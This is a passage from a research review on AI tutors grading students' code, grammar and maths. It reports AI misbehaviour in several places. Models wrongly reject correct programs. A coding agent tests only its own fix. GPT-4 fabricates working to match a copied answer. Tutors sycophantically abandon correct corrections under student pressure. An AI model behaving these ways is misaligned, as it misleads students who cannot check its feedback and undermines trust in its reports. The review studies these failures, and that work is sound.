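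The researchers then took 332 programs that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 had both correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, renaming a variable or adding an unused line. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java programs and 36% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5 rejected about half. Some of these rejections may be due to chance, because the researchers chose programs that had been accepted once and didn't retest the unchanged versions. The current models in Farrag's study seem more stable, changing their verdict in 2.6% of cases when asked the same question twice.

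Beginners often write loops and choose names in ways that an experienced programmer wouldn't. If a model's verdict changes with these choices, a tutor that relies on it could give opposite verdicts to two students with equivalent programs.

### Reading before judging

Jin and Chen's 2025 study includes two prompts designed to reduce false alarms. Both drop the request for a fix and separate understanding the task from looking for faults.

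With the first, the model lists everything the program must do to meet the requirement, including any special cases. It then marks whether the program satisfies each item before giving a verdict. For the function that counts positive numbers, the items might be to accept a list of numbers, count those above zero and return the count. A complaint that the function doesn't reject text as input would not match any of these items.

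With the second, the model describes what the program should do, separately describes what the code does, and compares the two descriptions point by point. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that the models failed to accept.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, list of obligations | HumanEval, two descriptions | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, list of obligations | MBPP, two descriptions |
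|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 28.0 | 14.6 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9 | 32.3 | 26.2 | 33.5 | 30.9 | 37.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 | 17.1 | 22.0 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

Most of the changes are improvements, and GPT-4o improved a lot on HumanEval. But the list of obligations made GPT-4o worse on MBPP, and the two descriptions made Gemini worse. The baseline also varies between studies. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval programs here with the verdict-only prompt and 26.2% in the 2026 study, so a gain of less than about 20 points may be no bigger than the difference between set-ups.

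The bigger limitation is that this study contains no buggy programs, so Jin and Chen can't say how many more bugs the new prompts let through.

Mahmud's experiment compared a standard prompt, which asked for the verdict before the reason, with one that asked for the reason first and told the model to trace the program step by step before deciding. The table gives the percentages of correct modules rejected and buggy modules accepted.

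| Model | Correct rejected, verdict first | Correct rejected, reason first | Buggy accepted, verdict first | Buggy accepted, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 19.3 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5 | 18.4 | 2.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6 | 15.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

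The two GPT-4.1 models became more accurate but also more lenient, since they missed more bugs. Gemma and GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms without missing more bugs, so their judgement improved. The strongest models had little room to improve.

Mahmud then tested the order of the answer separately from the instruction to trace the program, using the three models that had gained the most. Putting the reason before the verdict alone raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the model to trace the program but keeping the verdict first tripled the answer's length and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Doing both raised accuracy by 13 points. In 15 answers with the original order, a model had given its verdict and then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion, much as GPT-4o did in Jin and Chen's study. All 15 were correct when the reason came first.

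Both of Jin and Chen's improved prompts also put the verdict last, so the order may account for much of their benefit. Putting it last requires the model to write only a few hundred more words. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict takes far more computation and didn't help in Mahmud's tests. The model gave the same answer all five times for about 94% of the modules, including many that it got wrong.

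### Running the fix beside the original

Jin and Chen's other remedy uses the model's own fix as evidence about its verdict. They call it the Fix-guided Verification Filter, and it applies only when a model rejects a program and proposes a corrected version. The filter works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes extra test inputs that stay within the task's requirement.
2. A computer runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on the extra inputs.
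3. If both programs pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing that matters, so the filter reverses the rejection.
4. If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix has broken a working program, and the filter again reverses the rejection.
5. If the original fails and the fix passes, the bug was real and the rejection stands.
6. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If this settles nothing, the rejection stands.

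Suppose a model rejects the correct counting function and proposes the one-line version with `sum`. Both versions return 2 for [3, −1, 4] and 0 for an empty list, and they give the same result for every other list of numbers, so the filter would accept the student's program.

The table shows the average percentage of correct programs rejected before and after filtering, in the original study and in Farrag's repetition, which fixed the uncalled tests.

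| Benchmark | Jin and Chen, before | Jin and Chen, after | Farrag, before | Farrag, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8 | 16.3 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| MBPP | 69.0 | 28.9 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| QuixBugs | 51.0 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 9.7 |

The filter removed more than half of the false alarms in the original study but only 62 of 195 in Farrag's, partly because many of the remaining "false alarms" were correct rejections. In 82 cases, the filter kept a rejection because the fix and the original program gave different outputs on some extra input. Farrag checked these inputs against the requirements, which allowed the input in 64 cases. Among those, the requirement supported the fix in 57 cases and the original program in only 2.

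The filter also leads to a few more missed errors. If a model correctly rejects a buggy program but proposes a bad fix, and the tests are too weak to expose the original bug, the filter will reverse a correct verdict. In the original study, GPT-4o's rate of accepting buggy HumanEval programs rose from 0% to 1.8%. In Farrag's study, the overall rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, or to 1.5% when, as before, the MBPP tests were not called.

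A teacher with good tests can run them to decide whether a program works, and doesn't need the filter for that. The filter is more useful when tests are scarce, since comparing the program with the fix can expose a difference that no existing test covers. Farrag found that the examples printed in the task did as well as the benchmark's hidden tests, with 8.6% of correct programs rejected in both cases. Most exercises come with a few such examples. Just showing the model the results of running these examples helped much less, cutting false alarms by 0.4 points on the corrected labels, which may be no change at all.

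Without such a check, a student may follow a fix that makes a working program worse. Among fixes to programs that still counted as correct after Farrag's review, 29% failed the tests or didn't run. Fixes to buggy programs passed the tests 93% of the time. A tutor therefore has good reason to offer explanations and fixes, as long as it first tests that the fault is real.

Farrag gives an example of a fault that a tutor could confirm by running the function. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function for the greatest common divisor and traced its calls for 35 and 21. The function calls itself with 14 and 21, and then with 14 and 21 again, so it never finishes.

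Being able to run code doesn't guarantee that a model will make this check. Farrag gave 300 HumanEval programs to OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, and let it run code. It used commands on 171 of them, but in 168 of those cases it replaced the program with its own fix before running anything and tested only the fix. The agent caught every buggy program but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, about twice the average for the six models that couldn't run code. A working fix shows that the agent can solve the task, but the agent has to run the student's program to test whether it has a bug.

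## Learners' writing: grammar correction and needless changes

Grammatical error correction is the task of correcting the grammar, spelling, punctuation and some of the word choices in a learner's text. A sentence can't be run like a program to see whether it works, so markers have to decide what counts as a mistake as well as find it, and two competent markers will often decide differently. Researchers have worked on the task for decades. *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022) recounts that the first systems gave feedback to people learning English as a second language and covered only a few kinds of error, such as wrong articles and prepositions.

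Grammar correction benchmarks have long measured over-correction. Human annotators correct a set of learners' sentences, usually changing only what is wrong, and a scoring program compares a system's changes with theirs. Any change the annotators didn't make lowers the score.

### Minimal edits and fluency edits

*JFLEG* (2017), a benchmark of 1,511 sentences with four human corrections each, includes this one by a learner: "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". It can be corrected in two ways:

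- With minimal edits: "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it."
- With fluency edits: "They make such a good impression that people feel they have to buy it."

A minimal edit changes only what grammar and spelling require, while a fluency edit also changes wording to make it sound better. The first version is grammatical, but no native speaker would write it. The second also replaces "create", "so well" and "dragged", which break no rule once they are in the right form. The boundary isn't sharp, since some annotators would call "dragged to buy it" a wrong word choice and correct it even in a minimal edit.

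### Scoring edits with F0.5

An edit counts as correct if it changes the same words in the same way as an annotator's edit. *ChatGPT or Grammarly?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a learner's sentence about exercise and family illness. The table shows the parts of it that the annotators or ChatGPT changed.

| Learner | Annotators | ChatGPT | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an example | For example | For example | Yes |
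| exercising | exercising, or exercise | exercise | Yes |
| helpful for | no change | helpful in preventing | No |
| family potential disease | a potential family disease | potential family diseases | No |
| more chances | no change | more opportunities | No |
| to go exercise | to do exercise | to exercise | No |

ChatGPT made six edits and two of them match, so its precision is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. The annotators made four edits, counting the optional one, so its recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The standard score combines the two:

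F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

With a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.5, F0.5 is 1.25 × 0.33 × 0.5 ÷ (0.083 + 0.5) = 0.36. In counts, the formula is 1.25 × matches ÷ (1.25 × matches + needless edits + 0.25 × missed edits). A needless edit therefore weighs four times as much as a missed one, whereas in F1 they weigh the same. According to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), the field uses this weighting because it considers a wrong change worse than an error left alone.

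GECToR, an older system trained only for this task, just deleted "an". Its one edit matches, and it missed two, so it scores 0.71, twice as much as ChatGPT. But it left "family potential disease" and "go exercise" as they were. Matching can also be unfair. ChatGPT's "to exercise" is correct and simpler than "to do exercise", yet it counts against ChatGPT twice, as a needless edit and as a missed one. (Real tests add up the counts over all the sentences before applying the formula, so no single sentence matters this much.)

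### What the first tests of ChatGPT found

Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from CoNLL-2014, a standard set of essays by non-native speakers. ChatGPT had a precision of 51.2% and a recall of 62.8%, compared with 71.2% and 38.4% for GECToR. Two annotators examined 20 of the sentences and counted 30 over-corrections by ChatGPT, one by the commercial checker Grammarly and none by GECToR. ChatGPT left only three errors uncorrected, while Grammarly left 14 and GECToR 13. Any change beyond the annotators' own counted as an over-correction, so the 30 may include some improvements.

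Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. On the 4,477 test sentences of BEA-2019, the other standard benchmark, ChatGPT's precision was 30.5%. The annotators hadn't made more than two in three of its edits, although the prompt asked it to keep the sentence structure as far as possible. The set-up may partly explain the low score, since ChatGPT scored 34 out of 100 in this study, while other prompted OpenAI models from 2023 to 2025 scored 53 to 59 on the same test.

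### Newer models and ways to restrain them

Current models have little trouble with ordinary errors. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), GPT-4o corrected 38 of 39 common grammatical errors and GPT-5 corrected all 39. But newer models still change too much when given a simple request. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to fix all grammatical and spelling errors in CoNLL-2014, and it scored an F0.5 of 48.2. Three years earlier, ChatGPT had scored 50.3 with Fang and colleagues' first prompt.

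The next table compares results on the BEA-2019 test set, in percent. The figures are not all clear in Karpo and Chernodub's paper, so those marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, simple prompt (2023) | 30.5 | 69.0 | 34.4 |
| T5 large, trained for the task (2023) | 73.4 | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, simple prompt | about 53 | about 74 | about 56 |
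| Gemini 3.1 Pro, minimal-edit prompt, 15 sentences at a time | 74.1 | 68.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tuned prompt, 15 sentences at a time | 82.3 | about 66 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, trained for the task | 82.3 | about 67 | 78.7 |

Telling a model to make the smallest edits isn't enough on its own. On a separate development set, where all the scores are lower, this instruction raised Claude Opus 4.6's precision from 57.6% to 70.2% but cut its recall from 51.1% to 30.7%, and F0.5 hardly changed. (The paper seems to print these figures under GPT-5.4's name.) The instruction mostly made the model more reluctant to edit, much as the longer prompts in Jin and Chen's tests made GPT-4o quicker to reject programs. Adding eight examples of corrected sentences raised recall to 40.6%, while precision fell only to 66.1%.

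Karpo and Chernodub also found that models edit less when they receive many sentences at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when it corrected them one at a time, 43% in batches of 15 and 51% in batches of 120. They suggest that a longer input spreads the model's attention across more text, but they haven't tested this. The effect on F0.5 was small (less than one point for Gemini) because recall fell as precision rose.

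The tuned prompt contributed more. An AI agent examined the errors on the development set, changed the prompt one step at a time and kept the changes that helped, trying about a hundred versions per model. The Gemini prompt lists in plain language what to fix and what to leave alone, and one of its five examples needs no edit. Some of the gain probably comes from fitting the prompts to the habits of BEA-2019's annotators. On CoNLL-2014, the tuned prompts slightly lowered the scores of two of the smaller models among the six commercial ones, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

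In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) used another method, which needs no tuned prompt. They had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that recurred often enough. Necessary corrections tend to recur because there are few ways to fix an error such as a missing article, while stylistic changes vary from one attempt to the next. On BEA-2019, voting raised the precision of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 52.3% to 66.9% but lowered its recall from 61.6% to 51.5%.

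Without voting, Llama's precision was only 19.8% on a set of web text that contains few errors. A grammar checker, like a marker of mathematics, is less precise when errors are rare, so a larger share of its changes will be needless for a strong writer than for a beginner.

Training a model on annotators' corrections also helps. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised GPT-4o's F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development set from 45.9 to 66.0. The trained model still added adjectives and adverbs too freely, with a rate of false insertions above 50% for both, compared with 7% for spelling corrections.

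A school may not need much data to train a model for grammar correction. CASS's *When Less is More*, a post by an English teacher and researcher from a language research centre at Lancaster University, reports an experiment with 1,000 short essays by Korean learners. Training GPT-4o on about 500 examples gave most of the benefit, and no prompt did as well. Karpo and Chernodub's results suggest that newer models follow such prompts better, though the best prompts in their study also depended on thousands of annotated sentences.

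### Are fluency edits errors?

One objection to all these scores is that annotators disagree with each other. Fang and colleagues report a comparison on CoNLL-2014 with ten annotators, in which a human annotator averages 72.6 when scored against the other nine. ChatGPT's best score by a similar method was 71.7, compared with 53.2 against the official corrections, so some annotator had made many of its supposedly needless edits.

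The T5 model scored 81.2 by that method, well above the humans. Since T5 is unlikely to correct English better than people do, F0.5 seems to reward more caution than human annotators show. Even so, ChatGPT trailed T5 by 9.5 points. Three raters also found that, of four systems, ChatGPT made the most fluent corrections and was the most prone to over-correct.

Labib and colleagues tested whether their trained GPT-4o's edits were worse when they differed from the annotators'. Two other language models compared 1,730 such edits with the annotators' versions, and two people settled the cases on which the models disagreed. The judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 35.6% of comparisons and the annotators' in 26.2%, and rated the two equally good in 38.2%. The paper concludes that 73.8% of the differing edits were at least as good as the annotators'.

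The preference for GPT-4o's version came from the language models. Judging by the published percentages, the two people decided about 617 cases. They called 69% of these a tie, preferred the annotators' version in 18% and preferred GPT-4o's in 13%. These were the closer cases, so a high share of ties is unsurprising. The 73.8% also applies only to a model already trained to make minimal edits, whose departures from the annotators are probably milder than those of a model without that training.

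Some researchers therefore want to change the scoring. *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (Klinger, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's output with several legitimate corrections instead of one. Yuhao Zhan, Yuqing Zhang and colleagues have built an automatic judge that checks whether each edit is valid and agrees with human annotators 90% of the time. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) proposes rating only the corrected sentence.

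Rating the corrected sentence would avoid treating "to exercise" unfairly, but it would also hide some over-correction. Replacing "chances" with "opportunities" leaves a good sentence with the same meaning, so a rater has no reason to object. The rating doesn't show whether the original sentence needed changing, which is what a learner usually needs to know.

*The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL* (Masciolini, Caines and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition covering twelve languages that accommodated both norms, with one track for minimal edits and another for fluency. Goto and colleagues' results support this separation. On BEA-2019 and the web text, the best rule kept only edits that appeared in at least six to eight of the eight attempts, depending on the model. On JFLEG, where the human corrections are fluent, the best threshold was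 only one to three attempts. Whether a fluency edit counts as an error therefore depends on what the writer asked for.

### When a needless change harms a learner

If a learner writes "I enjoy to watch movies" and asks for a correction, the only mistake is "to watch", which should be "watching". The reply "I'm a huge film buff" is good English, but it doesn't show the learner that "enjoy" takes a different verb form. The CASS post argues against such rewrites using the noticing hypothesis, the idea that learners tend to acquire a form when they consciously notice it. It adds that rewrites often erase the learner's own voice and bring in vocabulary well above the learner's level. This is a reasonable argument from theory and classroom experience, but the experiment tested how to make a model hold back, so it doesn't measure how much learners lose when a model rewrites too much.

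Harm is more certain when the learner mistakes a change of style for a correction. A student who sees "chances" replaced by "opportunities" may conclude that "chances" was wrong and stop using it. This is a false alarm, like marking a correct step wrong. The changes can also be inconsistent. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* includes a sentence whose verb can be singular or plural depending on the order of the nouns. GPT-4o switched between the two forms in different settings without mentioning the ambiguity, so two learners could receive opposite corrections. GPT-5 chose one form and explained the rule.

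Changes of style can also give the false impression that a text has been thoroughly checked. The same study tested whether models corrected wrong technical terms in specialised English, and GPT-4o did so in only 2 of 19 cases. With its default settings, it made small changes of style to one such sentence but left the wrong terms in.

A freer correction is sometimes more helpful. In the sentence about exercise, the annotators kept "helpful for" a disease, which could mean that exercise is good for people who are already ill. ChatGPT wrote "in preventing" instead, which is probably what the learner meant, and a teacher might well have suggested it too. But if the guess is wrong, the learner gets a fluent sentence that makes a different claim, and may not know enough English to notice.

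Someone polishing a job application mostly wants good prose and may welcome changes that would distract a student preparing for a grammar test. A tutor could serve both by listing required corrections separately from optional suggestions. Goto and colleagues' voting method could possibly sort them, by showing edits that recur in every attempt as corrections and the rest as suggestions, but they haven't tried it with learners.

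## What students are told, and what it does for their learning

A student who hands in an exercise usually gets back a verdict, a reason and some advice, and any of these can be wrong. Including the right answer in the prompt doesn't prevent these errors, as the feedback on logic proofs showed.

### A statistics exam marked with the answers in hand

In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich took a mock exam online, and GPT-4 wrote feedback on each of their answers. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) checked all 2,389 messages. For each message, GPT-4 received the exercise, the student's answer, the scoring guidelines and the lecturers' solution, so it did not have to solve the problems itself.

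Even so, 167 messages (7.0%) contained at least one error. The average student received about 34 messages, of which two or three contained an error.

| Student's answer | Messages | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,151 | 30 | 2.6% |
| Wrong | 1,238 | 137 | 11.1% |

The 2.6% isn't quite a false alarm rate, because Herklotz and colleagues counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student, including a single wrong word. Some of these messages accepted the answer but had a problem elsewhere. GPT-4 also awarded the marks, so if the table uses those marks to separate right answers from wrong ones, a right answer that GPT-4 rejected would appear in the second row.

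GPT-4's errors were concentrated in a few exercises. It made none on 13 of the 38 exercises, while two others accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. In one of these two, students had to find quartiles from a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the table from an earlier part of the question. It told one student that the calculation was basically correct but used the wrong table, when GPT-4 itself was using the wrong one.

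The other exercise used a formula to predict a household's holiday spending from its income and whether it had children. The variable for children is 1 if there are any and 0 if there are none. In 30 messages, GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. One message gives this calculation for a household with two:

259.02 + 0.27891 × 2,700 − 66.72 × 2 = 945.36

The left side comes to 878.64. The formula gives 945.36 with the correct last number, 1, so GPT-4 probably copied the result from the lecturers' solution and added its own false working. A student who compared only the final answers would find nothing wrong.

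Some of GPT-4's errors came from small differences between the student's answer and the lecturers'. In ten messages, it objected to a correct reading of a coefficient over the difference between 0.3021 euros and 30 cents. In 14 others, it printed the lecturers' formula for the chi-squared statistic but explained a different, equally valid one.

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students will probably notice, such as the one about euros and cents, from "silent" errors, which are fluent but false explanations. For example, one message implied that a median can exist for nominal data (categories with no order). The researchers expect silent errors to do more lasting harm, which is plausible, but they didn't test which errors the students noticed. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback as useful. That rating can't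 show that the feedback was accurate, because students misled by a silent error wouldn't know the feedback was wrong.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model would very likely make fewer of these errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, compared ways of improving GPT-4o's feedback on the following year's mock exam and found that a carefully written prompt gave the best balance of quality and cost. But the study scored whether each message contained certain kinds of advice, not whether the advice was true, so it can't show whether the error rate fell.

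### Rating a tutor's reply

A message to a student can be accurate and still fail to help. "Good try!" contains no false statement, but a student who reads it may not realise that the answer was wrong. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduces MRBench, a benchmark for rating replies on more than accuracy. It has 192 conversations about school mathematics, each ending with a student's mistake or confusion. Real pupils took part in 60, and a language model played the student in the other 132.

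Seven language models and human tutors each wrote the next reply, which gave 1,596 replies in all. Four trained annotators rated the replies on eight qualities, mostly with "yes", "to some extent" or "no". Two of the qualities concern diagnosis:

- Mistake identification: the reply recognises that the student has made a mistake.
- Mistake location: the reply points accurately to a genuine mistake and to where it is.

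In one conversation, a pupil is asked for 5 times 6 and answers 50. A reply says that this isn't quite right, adds that 5 times 10 is 50, and asks the pupil to try again. It gets a "yes" for identifying the mistake.

The table gives the percentage of replies with the best rating for four of the eight qualities.

| Tutor | Mistake identified | Mistake located | Answer not revealed | Clear next step |
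|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 84.4 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.3 | 84.4 | 80.7 | 74.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 85.4 | 69.8 | 94.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemini | 63.0 | 39.6 | 67.7 | 42.7 |
| Expert human tutor | 76.0 | 63.0 | 90.6 | 76.0 |
| Novice human tutor (60 conversations) | 43.3 | 16.7 | 80.0 | 1.7 |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, yet the strongest two named the mistake more often than the expert human tutors did. The experts may still have noticed at least as many mistakes. A tutor who asks the pupil to check one line may know what is wrong without saying so, and the annotators could rate only what the reply contained.

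*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) gives some support for this. It analyses 2,444 replies from a larger collection of the same kind. The experts pressed students to check their answers and explain their reasoning more than the models did, while the models wrote longer and more polite replies. Among replies to the same mistake, those that pressed the student more tended to get higher ratings, while more polite replies tended to get lower ones.

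MRBench, like other tests made only of wrong work, can't measure how often a tutor corrects a student who was right. MathTutorBench includes correct solutions in its detection task, but it doesn't rate what the tutor then says about them.

### Programs that rate the tutors

Rating replies by hand is slow, so researchers want programs that can do it. More than 50 teams competed to build such programs in the BEA 2025 shared task. They received 2,476 replies with human ratings and had to predict the ratings of 1,547 others. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

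The best score for mistake identification was 71.8 out of 100. This measures how well a program reproduced the human ratings of AI tutors' replies, not the share of mistakes the tutors noticed. The score is a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes", "to some extent" and "no", so a program has to get the rare ratings right as well as the common one to score highly.

On the test set, the annotators judged that 73.6% of the tutors' replies identified the student's mistake, 8.9% did so to some extent and 17.5% did not. For pointing out where the mistake was, the shares were 58.1%, 7.8% and 34.1%. The replies came from strong models, weak models and human tutors, so these shares don't describe any one tutor.

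A program that rated every reply "yes" for identification would agree with the annotators 73.6% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 28.3. The best programs agreed 88.0% of the time. They did worse on location, where the top macro F1 was 59.8, and on whether the reply gave useful guidance, where it was 58.3. Automatic raters are thus less reliable at checking whether a tutor has found the right mistake than whether the tutor has mentioned one.

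The conversation that gave the programs the most trouble also shows a weakness in the ratings. In the problem, Pat has 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies for a family of 7, and the student has to find how much each person will get "if each person gets the same number of each dessert". The student worked out that each person would get 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies, but then objected that these numbers aren't the same.

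The division is right, and the student's only trouble is with the wording. GPT-4 confirmed the numbers and explained that the amounts of the three desserts don't have to match. The annotators gave this reply a "no" for identification, location, guidance and next step. The human expert replied that the answer should be 18, the total per person, and got a "yes" for location. GPT-4's reply was arguably more helpful, but the rating scheme assumes that every conversation contains a mistake to correct, so it gives tutors little credit for telling a student which part of the work is right.

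### Training a tutor not to invent mistakes

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, were more careful with right answers. They trained small models in two stages to reply to students' solutions. The models first learned to imitate about 200,000 tutor replies, then learned to prefer the better of two replies to the same solution. GPT-5 wrote the better reply, and GPT-4.1 made a worse version of it by introducing one kind of flaw, for example by adding a false statement, not mentioning the student's mistake or giving away the final answer.

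The training prompt includes an instruction not to invent errors or suggest corrections when the student's solution is correct. The first stage of training also includes correct solutions with replies that accept them, so that the model doesn't learn to assume a mistake. In the evaluation, GPT-5 first checks whether a reply contains numbers, calculations or details that appear in neither the problem nor the student's work. If it does, the reply gets no credit for its teaching.

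The next table shows the percentage of replies that passed the check. The trained models also received a correct solution and a note on whether the student's solution was right.

| Model | Student was wrong | Student was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, untrained | 15.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, after first stage | 75.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, after second stage | 70.6 | 63.2 |
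| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 2.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, after first stage | 39.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, after second stage | 42.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, second stage with extra pairs | 57.0 | 82.2 |

The first stage greatly improved replies both to students who were right and to students who were wrong. The second stage made GPT-4.1 nano much worse at replying to students who were right, even though the model had been told they were right. Smaller declines occurred elsewhere. Petukhova and colleagues ran both stages for nine combinations of model and input. The second stage lowered the pass rate for students who were right in eight of them and raised it for students who were wrong in seven.

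The make-up of the pairs may explain this. Each wrong solution has five pairs and the right ones have none, so the second stage trained the models only on students who had made a mistake. Petukhova and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and a reply can fail the check for reasons other than an invented mistake, such as a miscopied number. Adding pairs in which the student is right and the worse reply invents a mistake would test this explanation. The extra pairs in the last row, which Petukhova and colleagues made by changing numbers in good replies, helped both with students who were right and with students who were wrong.

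GPT-5's scores need some caution because it graded its own replies. It rated 76% of them as giving the student a clear next step, while a small model trained to rate tutors rated only 20% that way. GPT-5 often gave the full solution, which leaves the student with nothing to do. When ten people compared replies, they preferred the best of the trained Qwen models to GPT-5 in 54% of cases, most often because GPT-5 had revealed the answer. With only 105 comparisons across all the pairs of models, 54% is close to a tie.

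### When the student insists

A tutor can also correct a student properly and then withdraw the correction. Developers train models partly on people's preferences, and people tend to like agreement. Researchers call the resulting habit of agreeing sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* that it is especially harmful in tutoring, because students trust the tutor and usually can't check what it tells them.

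Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, covers six subjects and contains 360 misconceptions. In each conversation, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies and the student then presses for agreement in one of three ways. Suppose a student claims that (a + b)² = a² + b², which leaves out the term 2ab. The three kinds of pressure might go like this:

- Context switch: the student points out that the rule holds in arithmetic modulo 2, where only remainders after division by 2 count. This is true, because 2ab always leaves a remainder of 0, but it has nothing to do with the school exercise.
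- Authority: the student replies that the rule is in the class notes.
- Face-saving: the student asks the tutor not to say that the answer is wrong.

The student also shows one of three levels of confidence, which makes nine versions of each misconception. Only the tutor's second reply counts, and it fails if it endorses the misconception or makes the correction much less clear.

*Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, where Kasneci and Kasneci work, reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in about 14% of the time across 4,529 replies. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable to authority and face-saving than to a context switch, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave way to a context switch. A single average would hide this difference, and a developer would need a different remedy for each model. The 14% comes from two models, both now about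 a year old, and from misconceptions that a language model wrote for the purpose. Kasneci and Kasneci don't present it as an estimate for tutors in general.

Kasneci and Kasneci also discuss some objections. Deferring to a teacher's notes is often reasonable, since courses differ in their notation and preferred methods. The Munich lecturers, for example, had recommended one of the two formulas for chi-squared. Blunt correction can also discourage a student. They answer that a tutor can be as warm and tactful as possible, and fails only if it gives up a correction that the student needs. That distinction seems sensible but is hard to apply, because a gentle correction can look much like politely giving in to the student. They therefore use two judges and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a result is unreliable.

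A larger problem for a real tutor is that the student in EduFrameTrap is always wrong, so a tutor that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. But the student whom GPT-4 accused of using the wrong table had good reason to object, and a tutor trained to stand firm might have repeated the accusation.

Students in the truss benchmark push the tutor in the opposite direction, insisting that a correct solution is wrong. Neither benchmark includes a student who defends correct work against a tutor's mistaken correction. Including one would test whether a tutor can tell a good objection from a bad one, which matters more than how firmly it holds its position.

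### Does correction help people learn?

Ratings of replies can't show whether students learn from them. In an experiment in *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), 400 adults practised turning a description of a fence into an equation. In one problem, a rectangular yard has 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate in one of the sides of length x, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

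After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers had assigned at random:

- Correct answer: the right equation and nothing else.
- Generic explanation: the right equation with a prepared explanation and a diagram.
- Personalised explanation: the same, plus two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about the participant's own error.
- Guided correction: a chat in which Gemini 3.5 Flash held back the answer and asked questions until the participant found it, or for up to six replies.

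In one of the chats, a participant wrote x + 2y = 500 for the yard with the gate. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant gave 2x + 2y = 500. The tutor then asked how the gate changed this, and the participant removed a whole side. The participant reached the right equation only after the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it.

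Participants then took a test without feedback. The table gives their average scores on three harder versions of the practice problems and on one problem that combined several skills, and shows how helpful they found the feedback.

| Feedback | Minutes of practice | Practised skills | Combined problem | Helpfulness, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6.8 | 41% | 46% | 4.2 |
| Generic explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 41% | 4.4 |
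| Personalised explanation | 7.3 | 42% | 36% | 4.8 |
| Guided correction | 13.3 | 54% | 42% | 5.0 |

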